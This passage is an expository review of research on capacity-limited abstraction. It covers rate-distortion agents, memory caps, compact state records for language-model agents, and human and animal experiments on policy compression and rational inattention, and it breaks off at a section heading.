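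*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* recounts that in 2019 David Abel, Dilip Arumugam and colleagues treated state abstraction as lossy compression for an apprentice that learns from an expert. They measured error against the expert's demonstrations and used a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best compression. Other teams added information bottlenecks during training to help agents explore and transfer what they had learned to new tasks. These bottlenecks were training aids that the researchers could have removed, and the agents would then have used more information.

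### Settling for an easier target

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. The agent assigns a probability to each possible environment and updates these probabilities exactly, but a capacity limit restricts how much of this knowledge can influence its next action.

A learner usually tries to identify the best action. In a rich environment that can take far more information than the agent is able to use, so the theory gives it an easier target, an action that is good enough:

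R(D) = min I(E;A), subject to an average loss of at most D

Here E is the unknown environment, which replaces the world state, and the loss is the reward the agent gives up by not taking the best action. R(D) is Shannon's rate-distortion function, which never exceeds the information needed to identify the best action.

The capacity-limited algorithm, BLASTS, builds on Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. The agent therefore tries each action as often as it believes that action to be the best, so it keeps exploring. BLASTS instead draws many environments and runs Blahut–Arimoto to find the policy that best trades reward against information across all of them. It then picks one of them at random and follows the policy for that environment. With no penalty for using information, BLASTS is the same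 as ordinary Thompson sampling.

Arumugam and colleagues tested BLASTS on choosing among three slot machines, or arms. The agent expected average payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. The researchers raised the penalty on information, λ, which corresponds to 1/β, from 0.01 to 10,000. Below 0.1, the agent behaved like an ordinary Thompson sampler. As λ rose from 0.1 to 10, it stopped choosing the worst arm and then the middle one, until it always chose the best. Above 10, its choices spread out again and approached equal probabilities.

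The agent's behavior in the middle range fits the theory. It treats all the environments it considers possible alike, much as the two-task agent did when it always took the shared action. In the entry test described earlier, if the agent uses only the best arm, the sum for the middle arm is exp(β² − β). This exceeds 1 only when λ is below 1, so the agent should always take the best arm when λ is higher.

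The return to random choice is therefore not optimal. Arumugam and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the penalty on information has become too high for the agent even to exploit what it knows, but the algorithm probably stopped too early. Blahut–Arimoto starts from equal probabilities and moves away from them more slowly as λ rises. At λ = 10,000 it would need about 46,000 rounds to give the best arm a probability of 99 per cent. An agent with little computing time might well stop before then, but its randomness would come from that time limit, which λ doesn't measure.

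Only the penalty on information encouraged the agent to group environments in this experiment. The merging therefore counts as an effect of the capacity limit, although it produced one coarse group and no hierarchy. The merging also affects later learning. The agent believes there is a 24 per cent chance that the middle arm is better than the one it always takes. If the reward from the chosen arm is roughly what the agent expected, it may never learn whether the middle arm is better.

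### A cap on memory

In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) impose a hard cap of B bits on the mutual information between an agent's memory and everything it has observed. This limits only the average amount of information retained. The agent must predict the current values of hidden quantities that drift over time, based on noisy readings of them. It updates its memory using only the old memory and the newest reading.

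The problem has an exact solution in many cases. With one quantity, the best prediction is the one an unlimited agent would make, shrunk towards the average and with random noise added. The agent doesn't sort values into bins. Each extra bit of memory removes three-quarters of the remaining error that the cap causes.

With several independent quantities, the agent must also divide its memory among them. Let vᵢ be the variance of an unlimited agent's predictions of quantity i. The best division gives that quantity

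½ log₂(vᵢ/c) bits if vᵢ is greater than c, and none otherwise

where the cut-off c makes the total equal B. The agent completely ignores any quantity below the cut-off.

One of the examples that Wen and colleagues use has 300 quantities. From one step to the next, 100 of them keep 99 per cent of their value, 100 keep 95 per cent and 100 keep 90 per cent, and all receive equal amounts of fresh noise. Solving the formula for this example gives three ranges:

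- Up to about 118 bits, the agent tracks only the 100 slowest-changing quantities.
- From there to about 223 bits, it also tracks the middle 100.
- Above that, it tracks all 300.

An agent that ignores a quantity treats situations alike if they differ only in that quantity. These groups are exact, and the cap produces them without any reward for grouping. They also nest, because a larger memory only adds quantities to the list. Of the learning agents discussed here, this one comes closest to the full thesis that a limit creates nested levels.

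Even so, no intermediate level would appear if all 300 quantities drifted at the same rate, because the agent would give each the same share of memory. The agent also has an exact model of how the quantities evolve, and it only has to predict, not act. Wen and colleagues could not establish the best way to divide a small memory when the quantities influence one another, and small memories are where the grouping would be coarsest.

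### When to refine a coarse description

An agent that starts with coarse groups has to decide when to refine them. Fernando Rosas proposes a rule for this in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*. It comes from a bound on how far the agent's estimates of value can be from the true ones:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error is the largest change that one more round of updates would make to the values in the simplified problem. The abstraction error measures how much each state differs from the states that stand for it. It uses a graded form of bisimulation that, like a homomorphism, allows actions to swap labels.

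The proof starts from the fact that any set of value estimates is wrong by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change that one round of updates in the original problem would make to it. Part of this change appears within the simplified problem. The rest is lost when the agent translates values into the simplified description and back, and the differences between merged states limit the size of this loss.

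If γ is 0.95, the abstraction error is 0.01 and the learning error is 0.09, the bound is 2. Once practice has reduced the learning error to 0.01, the bound is 0.4, and further practice with the same groups cannot bring it below 0.2. Rosas has the agent refine its groups when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

To get a range of descriptions from coarse to fine, he minimises

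I(W;X) + λ I(W,A;Y|X) + βD

where X is the abstract state, Y is the abstract action, and D is the average difference between a state–action pair and the pair that represents it. The first term counts the information kept about states, and the second counts what the abstract action adds. The factor λ, which here has a different role from the price in BLASTS, lets a designer restrict action information more or less strictly than state information. As before, a low β gives a coarse description.

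He tried the method on three standard problems. In Four Rooms, an agent walks through doorways to one of four goals. In Taxi, it collects a passenger and drops them off. In DoorKey, it must fetch a key and open a door before reaching its goal. The table gives the share of the original problem that remained when the adaptive agent first earned the best possible return.

| Problem | State–action pairs | Exact grouping | Adaptive grouping | States | Actions |
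|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 86.4% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% | 66.5% | 23.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% | 37.3% | 35.7% |

The adaptive figure is the product of the last two columns. It counts effective numbers of symbols, so a symbol the agent rarely uses adds little. The exact grouping is a homomorphism. Ordinary bisimulation gave no reduction in any of the three problems.

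The compression fits the structure of each problem. Four Rooms has many similar positions, so most of the compression is in the states. In Taxi, picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places, so most of the compression is in the actions. The agent performed almost perfectly at an intermediate resolution in Four Rooms and DoorKey, but in Taxi coarse resolutions lost too much information and performance improved only at fine ones. The comparison with exact grouping is somewhat uneven, because an exact grouping preserves the value of every action, including bad ones, while the adaptive agent only has to choose well.

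Rosas also tested rings of two to seven computers. Each computer is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down, and the agent can reboot only one at a time. He looked for the first description that supported 99 per cent of the full return. This description kept a smaller share of the original information as the rings grew. On average, its abstract states carried 0.97 bits about how many computers had failed and 1.2 bits about local patterns of failure. He had not programmed the method to look for such patterns, although he had built an environment in which they mattered.

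These experiments test less than the theory covers. The agents knew all rewards and transitions in advance, so they were planning rather than learning from experience. Rosas kept λ at 1 and used a simplified method that compresses states and actions together, then calculated their separate shares. His switching rule used the average difference between merged pairs, but the bound requires the worst case. In Four Rooms, which has 416 states, the worst case could be hundreds of times the average.

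Finding the groups also takes a lot of computation. For Taxi, the method needs about 4.5 million distinct distances between state–action pairs, while solving the original problem takes about 300,000 updates over 100 full rounds. As with the optimal default in Genewein and Braun's model, much of the computation happens before the simplified description becomes useful.

The agents also had ample capacity. Rosas allowed as many abstract symbols as there were original state–action pairs, and the penalty on information produced the compression. He set the steps in β by hand, using 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 for Four Rooms, so the agent passed through several resolutions because of the values he chose. He also notes that successive descriptions need not nest. The results are good evidence that an agent can discard much of a problem and still act optimally, but they don't show whether distinct levels would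 form if β rose smoothly.

### Fewer states in larger problems

Grouping states coarsely may help an agent apply what it has learned to a larger problem. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid without knowing its position. After each move it learns only whether it has come closer to the goal. To play well, it needs to distinguish only eight directions of movement, however far away the goal is.

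They prove a bound on how much reward the agent loses when it moves from a training task to a different test task. Part of the loss comes from merging histories that require different actions. Another part comes from abstract states that are common in the test but that the agent rarely or never met in training. If there are n abstract states, m actions and T training steps, the terms that mainly determine the best number of states are

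1/nᵐ + (n − 1)/(T + n − 1)

As the groups become finer, the first term falls and the second rises. With four available actions, and ignoring the unknown constants, the sum is lowest at five abstract states after 1,000 training steps and at 13 after 100,000. The number of groups that minimizes the sum therefore grows less than threefold when experience grows a hundredfold. The calculation assumes that the frequencies of abstract states in training and testing are drawn at random, which may not be true of real tasks.

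For the hot-and-cold game, Mustakim and Lehnert grouped histories by their last few moves and signals. They listed every history that could arise from starting points within three steps of the goal and recorded how often each action was best after it. They then tested the resulting policy from 50 steps away. The policy made the fewest mistakes when it used the last four steps. Shorter histories gave too little information about the direction of the goal, and longer ones were often missing from the records, in which case the agent chose at random.

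The best abstraction in this test was still fairly large. With four moves and two signals, there can be up to 4,096 four-step histories, but the agent needs only eight directions.

In a second task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor that shows whether to go left or right, then sees nothing until it reaches the goal. With just three abstract states, one for each sign and one for the goal, a policy learned near the goal worked perfectly at any distance, while a policy based on the complete history soon did no better than chance. The success depended on training with both signs, because an agent that had seen only one would not have learned how to respond to the other.

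Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that restricting an agent to few abstract states is necessary for this kind of generalisation. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, that the agent must be able to use a coarse description. Mustakim and Lehnert chose the abstractions themselves, and the agent did badly with long histories because it had no way to use a partial match. An agent with a longer memory could look up the last eight steps and, if it found no record of them, fall back on the last four.

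Such an agent would also have nested levels, since every eight-step history contains a four-step one. It would use these levels because its experience was patchy, and would do so even with unlimited memory.

### What a language-model agent has to remember

An agent built on a language model usually rereads the whole history of its task before each action. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace this history with a short record, which a computer program updates after every step. The model that chooses the actions, GPT-5.6 Luna, stays the same. The search for a good program maximises

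success rate − λ × average number of input tokens

where tokens are the small pieces of text that the model reads. A program qualifies only if it keeps at least 90 per cent of the full-history agent's success and uses fewer tokens than the program the search started from. They set λ at 0.0005, so saving 200 tokens counts as much as ten percentage points of success.

A second copy of the model compares successful and failed attempts, and a third proposes changes to the program. Chittepu and colleagues ran this search separately for six types of household task in the text game ALFWorld and four types of experiment in ScienceWorld. They compared the results with those from using the full history and from ACON, a method that learns guidelines for summarising long histories. The table gives the success rate and the average number of input tokens for half of the task types.

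| Task | Full history | Learned program | ACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 100%, 281 | 96%, 82 | 100%, 183 |
| Heat and place | 74%, 555 | 85%, 172 | 25%, 201 |
| Place two objects | 90%, 430 | 86%, 402 | 42%, 203 |
| Classification | 50%, 395 | 44%, 169 | 38%, 239 |
| Forces | 42%, 394 | 75%, 412 | 50%, 208 |

Individual rows are noisy. For the forces task, for example, the learned program kept the last 40 steps, which was the whole history, so the apparent improvement is due to chance. Over three runs on 254 new tasks of all ten types, the learned programs did 1.7 percentage points better than keeping the full history, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.8 to 5.3. They did 10 points better than an equally long record of the most recent steps, so performance depends on what the agent keeps as well as how much.

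The programs group histories into states. The program for picking up and placing an object records the agent's location, what it is holding and which places it has yet to search. Once the agent finds the object, the program deletes the list of places left to search, so histories that differ only in that list are grouped into the same state.

This grouping came from the reward for brevity rather than a capacity limit, since the model could easily read the full histories of a few hundred tokens. The search also found the categories with help from the language model that wrote the programs, whose prior knowledge included that being clean, hot or held might matter in a household task. Each search selected a single program rather than a series of coarser and finer ones.

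The finished programs run without any further calls to a language model, but finding them took repeated trials and repairs. The first proposal met the requirements in only two of the ten task types. This fits the older view that discovering good groups takes a lot of effort.

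## Human learning and choice under limited capacity

Researchers imposed limits on most of the learning agents above, but people's attention, memory and time already restrict how closely their choices can follow their circumstances. Psychologists can therefore test whether people simplify as the theory prescribes, though they must infer the size of the limit from behaviour.

Everyone makes mistakes, so the useful evidence is which ones they make. Suppose someone sees one of three equally common pictures and presses one of three keys. Key A earns 1 for two of the pictures, key B earns 1 for the third, and every other combination earns nothing. A merely noisy agent weights each key by exp(βU) and has no default that it can adapt to the task. At β = 2, it presses the right key 79 per cent of the time and each wrong key 11 per cent of the time, whichever picture it sees.

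The best information-limited agent also has a default, which at β = 2 is to press A 72 per cent of the time and never press C. When the third picture appears, the agent wrongly presses A 26 per cent of the time. It tends to err towards the action that is common across states, whereas the noisy agent spreads its mistakes evenly. Psychologists call this account of behaviour "policy compression".

The lean is weaker evidence than it may seem that limits create groups. This agent presses A every time, and so treats all three pictures alike, only when β is below about 0.69. Above that value, it still responds differently to the third picture. It responds the same way to the first two, but so would an unlimited agent, because those pictures have the same best key.

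### Three pictures and three keys

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested for this tendency in 200 people recruited online. Participants learned from feedback which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Each of three tasks paired a control block with a block that should change how people compress their policies.

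In one task, a single picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, so its key was correct most often. In another, two of the three pictures had two equally good keys, and one of these keys was right for all three. In the last task, one key was best for two of the three pictures, and the time limit for responding fell from two seconds to one.

The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people. Where it lists two values for the lean, each is for a different picture.

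| What changed | Where people leaned | Size of the lean | Change in policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture became more frequent | Towards its key, when they got another picture wrong | 0.25 and 0.15 | None detected |
| One key became right for every picture | Towards that key over an equally good one | 0.31 and 0.34 | Fell by 0.20 |
| Time to respond halved | Towards the common key, for the picture with a different best key | 0.32 | Fell by 0.50 |

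These effects are modest but specific. If the effect follows a bell curve across people, a d of 0.25 means that about 60 per cent of participants leaned the predicted way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Under time pressure, people pressed the common key more often for the picture where it was wrong, but they did not press the second-best key more often for the other two. A general rise in carelessness would have affected all three pictures.

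Only the task with the universally correct key gave people a reason to group all three pictures together. Someone who always pressed that key would have earned the full reward without looking at the pictures. An agent with any penalty on using information, however small, should therefore settle on that key and treat all three pictures alike. If the penalty is close to zero and the agent knows the rewards but starts with no preference among the keys, Blahut–Arimoto raises the key's share to about 67, 87 and 95 per cent in the first three rounds. With a larger penalty, the share rises more slowly.

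On average, people moved only a little in this direction. Their policy complexity fell by 0.20 standard deviations, whereas the simplest perfect policy would have reduced it to zero. Some people may have come close to that policy, since those with the simplest policies also had by far the strongest lean (r = −0.82), although both measures come from the same choices. A strict cap on information would explain the weak average effect better than a penalty on information does, because an agent with spare capacity under a cap loses nothing by alternating between equally good keys.

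Lai and Gershman also reanalysed an experiment in which 40 people learned picture sets of different sizes. The tendency to choose common actions grew slightly as the number of pictures increased, but perhaps not steadily. They interpreted this as a fixed resource being spread over more states, leaving less precision for each.

### A limit, an aspiration or a habit

Lai and Gershman fitted eight models to the choices and response times. Five penalize policy complexity. The other three are two versions of standard reinforcement learning and a model that combines reinforcement learning with a short-term memory that forgets. These three learn about each picture separately, so they don't predict a bias towards keys that are useful for other pictures, and they fitted the data worse.

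The five compression models scored nearly the same on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The best-scoring model adjusts β to reach a reward that the person is content with (an aspiration level) and has no fixed capacity. This resembles Simon's satisficing. Lai and Gershman preferred a hybrid with both a capacity and an aspiration level, because its simulated learning curves looked more like the participants'.

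They then tested their method on artificial data that the hybrid had generated. The models without compression scored about 7,900 points worse on average than the compression models, but the best three compression models were within 72 points of one another, and the method couldn't reliably identify which one had produced the data. The experiment is therefore much better at detecting whether people compress than at determining whether they do so because they can't process more or because they don't care to. People's policy complexity in one task correlated with their complexity in the others at 0.43 to 0.57, which could reflect either a stable capacity or a stable willingness to make an effort.

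In all three tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. This is some evidence against the rival models, which predict the opposite, and it fits the idea that people spend time moving from a default to a response that suits the picture. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) simulated agents that cross a grid while avoiding holes or a cliff, and set the response time in each cell by how far the policy there departs from the default. A heavier penalty on information made the agents faster almost everywhere, but they remained slow beside the hazards, where a wrong step has serious consequences. This account predicts that people can be careful in a few places without slowing down everywhere, but the prediction still needs to be tested with people.

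Habit is harder to rule out than noise, because a tendency to repeat frequent actions would raise their probability, as the default in the optimal policy does. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces the idea that people repeat actions regardless of reward to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who proposed it more than a century ago. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* likewise models choices with a reward-seeking process and a repetition process that ignores value.

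*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people and found that a fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process explained their learning best. Neither process was standard reinforcement learning, so showing that a model outperforms standard reinforcement learning doesn't rule out this alternative. How the alternative bears on the lean depends on what the habit attaches to, because a general habit of pressing A would spread to other pictures, but a habit of pressing A for one picture wouldn't.

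A small study of mice raises the same difficulty. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Lak (2024) analysed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right. The mice typically earned within about 3 per cent of the best reward possible for their policy complexity. Their choices shifted towards the direction they chose most often in that session.

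The mice's dopamine response to a reward was smaller when the action departed further from their default, after accounting for the size of the reward and how much reward they should have expected. A learning signal that subtracts a penalty for information from the reward would behave this way, which gives some support for the penalty beyond the evidence from choices. But the mice's behavioural responses changed gradually with the contrast of the pattern, so they are better evidence of bias than of state grouping.

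### Too many keys to consider

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, gave people a task that resembles Genewein and Braun's two-task example. The task had six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had its own correct key, which earned 1, and the other pictures' keys lost 0.18. The seventh key was a safe option that earned 0.2 for every picture. Participants knew the correct keys in advance and had to respond within 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the block.

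An agent that presses the safe key regardless of the picture treats all six pictures as one group. If the agent is penalised for using information, it should do this when β is below about 1.40. At β ≈ 1.40, it should switch to the six specific keys and choose the right one 51 per cent of the time. If the amount of information it can use is capped instead, its use of the safe key should rise smoothly as the cap tightens.

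People did use the safe key more when the deadline was shorter, and their policy complexity, their reward and the number of different keys they pressed all fell. The increase in safe choices is some of the better evidence that a limit makes people merge situations, because the experimenters changed only the time available. But as in the two-task example, they had also supplied an action that made merging worthwhile.

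The number of keys people used is harder to explain with a limit on information. The six pictures are interchangeable, so the best policy at any information rate above zero uses all six specific keys. Yet some people used fewer, and people used more keys when the deadline was longer.

Suppose someone always gets three of the pictures right and presses the safe key for the other three. She earns 0.60 on average and uses 1.79 bits. With the same number of bits, she could have followed the blurred policy, choosing among all six specific keys, and earned 0.86 by getting 88 per cent of the pictures right. Using the safe key puts the last three pictures into a real group, but it earns her 0.26 less on average.

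Liu and Gershman explain such losses by a separate limit on how many actions people consider. This is closer to a codebook limit than to a penalty on information, so the groups it produces may be arbitrary. They acknowledge that their task lacks regularities that would encourage hierarchy or abstraction. In their simulations, an agent that has a simple policy and can consider only a few actions benefits from sampling actions that are good across many states.

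Thirteen of the 75 people in the analysis fit neither limit. They used six or seven different keys but earned less than they would have by always pressing the safe one. Noisy memories of what each key earned could explain their results. The main results held without these thirteen. Liu and Gershman had already excluded 26 other people who often missed the deadline, so the analysis leaves out many of those who struggled most with the time limit.

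### Whether learning transfers

To test whether a person represents two pictures as the same thing, researchers can teach the person something new about one picture and check whether they apply it to the other. This test is stricter than checking whether the person presses the same key for both pictures, which doesn't show a shared representation. *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood* defines acquired equivalence as increased generalisation between stimuli that look different but have been paired with similar outcomes.

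Pigeons passed such a test in an experiment that *Macphail (1987) Revisited* recounts. They first learned to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or a vertical line. They then learned to choose a blue light after the red light, and also chose it after the vertical line without any training on that pair. Unlike a bias towards one key, this transfer is evidence that the birds had grouped the red light and the vertical line, because they used the shared response to extend what they had learned.

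People don't always generalize between things that share an association. In *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, participants learned that two faces went with the same scene, and then that one of the faces also went with a second scene. When they had to choose a scene for the other face, they picked the second scene 73 per cent of the time if the faces resembled each other. If the faces didn't, they picked it 44 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from chance (50 per cent). A shared association was not enough in this experiment, and resemblance is a property of the faces, not of people's capacity.

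*Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants* reports that older people transferred less even though they could tell the original stimuli apart. If ageing tightens the limits on memory and attention, a simple account based on those limits would predict more merging, and so more transfer. But ageing may impair the process that forms groups as well as the capacity that grouping would save.

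Fang and Sims (2025) used efficient coding to explain human generalisation. A learner that codes efficiently represents its situation in no more detail than it needs to earn reward. Wu and Sims cite the result as an improvement on standard reinforcement-learning accounts. Efficient coding goes further than policy compression because it simplifies the learner's internal description of its situation, which determines what transfers, as well as its choice of action. Better predictions of transfer would therefore be evidence that people group states rather than that their responses are biased.

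They still wouldn't establish that limited capacity causes the grouping. An agent with spare capacity can also learn faster by treating equivalent stimuli as one, because it then learns about all of them from each experience. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to tighten the capacity limit, keep the opportunities to learn the same, and see whether transfer increased.

Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, studied how people learn to ignore an irrelevant feature. Thirty-three participants learned which of two fruits a cartoon character preferred. The characters varied in colour, stripe direction and mouth direction, which gave eight combinations. Only two of these features mattered in each block. Participants knew this but had to find out which two, and they earned more if they learned faster.

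Cortese and colleagues compared two learning models. One learned separately about all eight combinations of features. The other left out the irrelevant feature, leaving four states. When direction was irrelevant, for example, anything it learned about a green, striped character facing left also applied to the same character facing right. The four-state model fitted 47 per cent of the blocks better. For most people, the eight-state model fitted the first block better and the four-state model fitted the last.

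This is evidence of grouped states because the models differ in what transfers. Once both have learned the rule, they choose the same fruits and have the same policy complexity, which is 1 bit if the rule divides the combinations evenly. A researcher who measured only how much people's choices depended on the character couldn't tell which description people were using.

The order of events fits the older view of abstraction better than the limits account. People seemed to begin with the detailed description and reach the compact one with experience, even though their capacity presumably stayed the same. This evidence calls for some caution because the four-state model was given the two relevant features from the start, and the blocks attributed to it were also the ones people learned quickly, so part of the shift could reflect people getting better at the task in other ways. Cortese and colleagues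 also excluded people who failed to learn the rule in three or more blocks or completed too few blocks.

Brain scans suggested that value guides the choice of features. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks how valuable things are, was higher in blocks that fitted the four-state model. The region's coupling with the visual cortex was stronger when people expected a high reward, and people who showed a larger difference learned the rules faster.

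To test whether value causes abstraction, Cortese and colleagues invited 22 of the participants back. The participants earned money for making a disc on a screen grow, without knowing that its size depended on how closely activity in their visual cortex matched the pattern for one of the features. They then did the fruit task again. The four-state model fitted 70 per cent of the blocks in which the rewarded feature mattered and 51 per cent of those in which it didn't.

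Reward changed which description people used, even though the experimenters did not manipulate capacity. This doesn't contradict the theory of limited agents, in which utilities determine which distinctions are worth making, but it means that researchers can't infer a tighter capacity limit from more abstract behaviour. Each block also had only one useful coarse description, so the experiment couldn't show several levels of abstraction or a hierarchy.

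### Rats that kept the odours apart

In *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) found that animals can miss a useful grouping despite long practice. They analysed 322 sessions from 22 trained rats. On each trial, a rat smelled one of three odours and then went to the left or right well for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would give a reward, another that only the right well would, and the third that the rat could choose either.

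Within a block of trials, one well gave a larger or quicker reward than the other, and the wells swapped roles between blocks. The size and delay of the reward depended on the well, not the odour. A rat that had just received a large reward on the left after the "left" odour could therefore have used this information when it next smelled the free-choice odour.

Almost none of the rats applied what they learned about a well under one odour to the other odours. After a rat had made a poor free choice, extra rewarded trials with the other two odours didn't improve its next free choice. A model that learned separately about each combination of odour and well fitted the choices far better overall than one that shared what it learned about the wells, which came out ahead for only one rat. When Song and colleagues allowed partial sharing, they estimated an ordinary learning rate of between 0.22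 and 0.28 for the average rat, but a rate of at most 0.01 for applying what it learned to another odour.

The rats' behavior is hard to explain by capacity limits alone. Their memories are finite, so if limited capacity pushed animals towards the coarsest adequate description, they should have found the shared one, which has four states instead of six and would have earned them slightly more reward.

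A defender could correctly answer that the theory penalizes the information rate, not the number of things a rat remembers. Suppose the left well is better and a rat has learned to choose perfectly. Given how often each odour occurred, its choices use about 0.91 bits per trial, whether or not it has merged any odours. The rat goes left for both the free-choice odour and the "left" odour, and we can't tell that it stored them separately until the wells swap roles.

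But this defence gives up much of what the theory was supposed to explain. If the information rate is the same whether or not a rat shares knowledge between the two odours, a limit on that rate can't explain why the rat would form a shared representation. It can explain why the rat responds to both odours in the same way, but that falls short of abstraction in the sense that matters for learning.

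Song and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. In their simulations, sharing added only about 0.05 drops of sugar water per trial, or roughly 5 per cent, so the rats had little incentive. Rats are also exceptionally good at telling odours apart, which may have made odour the natural basis for learning. In other experiments, animals have transferred fear from one stimulus to another that had earlier led to the same food, so the failure here doesn't mean they can't form such groups.

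The coarser description, despite having fewer states, may be harder to use. To share what it learns about the wells, a rat has to represent the combination of odour and place in a way that separates valid choices from invalid ones, while the six-state description can treat odour and place as separate features. The coarser description would then need more mental resources, and an animal with limited capacity might sensibly keep the finer one. A few rats did rely more on the coarser description in their later sessions, but this didn't bring them more reward.

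## Whether people group the situations the theory says they should

A penalty on the information rate makes an exact prediction about choices, though it couldn't predict whether the rats would share what they learned between odours. In the formula for the optimal policy, a world state matters only through the utility of each action in it. If every action has the same utility in one state as in another, the agent must take each action equally often in both, and so make the same mistakes at the same rate. This holds however different the two states look and however closely either one resembles states that call for a different action.

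Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are white and poisonous, a quarter are white and edible, and a quarter are orange and edible. A picker earns 1 for taking an edible mushroom or leaving a poisonous one, and nothing otherwise. At β = 2, the formula predicts that she decides correctly 88 per cent of the time for each kind. It has no term for resemblance, so it leaves out the extra mistakes most people would expect her to make with the edible white mushrooms, which look like the poisonous ones.

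Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression. If all the states across which each available action has the same utility are merged into one, with their combined probability, the agent's choices should stay the same. If white mushrooms replaced all the orange ones, the picker should still be right 88 per cent of the time.

They also prove that mutual information is the only measure of information cost in a certain family that has the property. In this family, the cost is the average of T(belief after looking) minus T(belief before looking), where T is any strictly convex function, which ensures that learning more always costs more. Mutual information is the case where T is the negative of entropy.

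The proof starts with problems that have at least four states. The axiom implies that relabelling the states can't change the cost, and that the marginal cost of shifting belief from state j to state i has the form f(γᵢ) − f(γⱼ), where γᵢ is the probability the agent gives state i after looking. Splitting one state into two with the same utilities must leave choices unchanged, which holds only if x times f′(x) is the same for every probability x. So f is a logarithm, and adding up the marginal costs gives entropy.

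The theorem makes the prediction worth testing because, if people treat states with equal payoffs differently, a better estimate of β won't fix the model and the cost function has to change.

### Counting red balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anybody could have counted the balls, and a few people did. The mistakes therefore reflect how much effort people were willing to make, which fits a model where getting more information takes more effort better than one with a hard cap on information.

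In the first experiment, which had 28 participants, either 49 or 51 balls were red, with equal probability. One action always paid 50 points. A second action paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less than 50 if there were 49. Participants chose the second action 28 per cent of the time when there were 51 red balls. Dean and Neligh then added a third action, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. With the third action available, participants chose the second action 56 per cent of the time when there were 51 red balls.

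If people saw the screen through a fixed amount of noise, adding an action could only make them choose the old ones less often. The rise therefore means that they began to look more carefully. With the safe action available and little to gain from looking, many had treated 49 and 51 alike, and the new action gave them a reason to tell the two apart. Their capacity presumably stayed the same, so changing the available actions was enough to make them stop grouping the two numbers.

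The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer from 5 to 95 points. Average accuracy among the 52 participants rose only from 67 to 75 per cent. If the penalty per unit of mutual information were fixed, the log odds of a correct answer should rise in proportion to the reward, so someone who is right 67 per cent of the time for 5 points should almost always be right for 95. To fit both averages, the penalty would have to be about twelve times higher at the larger reward.

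Average accuracy across a mixture of careful and careless people would also respond slowly to the reward, but Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. In 66 of 221 comparisons, a person's accuracy responded significantly more slowly than the theory predicts, and in only 8 did it respond significantly faster. A fixed cap doesn't fit the data either, because it predicts that accuracy won't respond to the reward at all. A value of β estimated at one level of stakes is therefore a poor guide to how people will group situations at another.

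A weaker version of the theory did well. It assumes only that people weigh the benefit of information against some cost, whatever form that cost takes. In this experiment, it requires that people make sensible use of what they know and don't become less accurate as the reward rises. For 81 per cent of participants, the data showed no significant violation of either requirement.

The third experiment tested when people stop telling two states apart. Suppose that when the states are equally likely, someone is right 70 per cent of the time when she picks action A. If the state in which A is correct then becomes 75 per cent likely, she should always pick A without looking, because a look of the usual quality would leave her less sure than she already is. This prediction follows from every cost in the family that Caplin and colleagues consider. About 30 per cent of the participants who should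 have stopped looking always chose A, compared with at most 13 per cent of those who should have kept looking. People therefore do merge states completely, and more often when they should, but much less often than the theory predicts. Dean and Neligh point out that some screens may have been easier than others, which would tempt people to look occasionally.

The fourth experiment tested invariance under compression. The number of red balls could take up to 20 equally likely values, centred on 50. One action paid $10 if the number was in the lower half of the range, and the other paid $10 if it was in the upper half. With 20 possible values, the first action was correct from 41 to 50. A penalty on mutual information implies that people should be equally accurate for 41 and for 50.

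The 23 participants made the most mistakes near the boundary, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball farther from it. They did not treat numbers with the same payoff, such as 41 and 50, as one group.

Another 24 people did a version with letters, which a later draft omitted for brevity. They had to find the letter that appeared most often in a grid and decide whether it came before or after a boundary in the alphabet. Their accuracy did not detectably depend on how far the letter was from the boundary. An M doesn't look more like its neighbours in the alphabet than an A does, while 50 red balls look very much like 51. So invariance seems to fail because states look alike on the screen, and it may be a reasonable approximation where neighbouring states are easy to tell apart.

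### Charging more for fine distinctions

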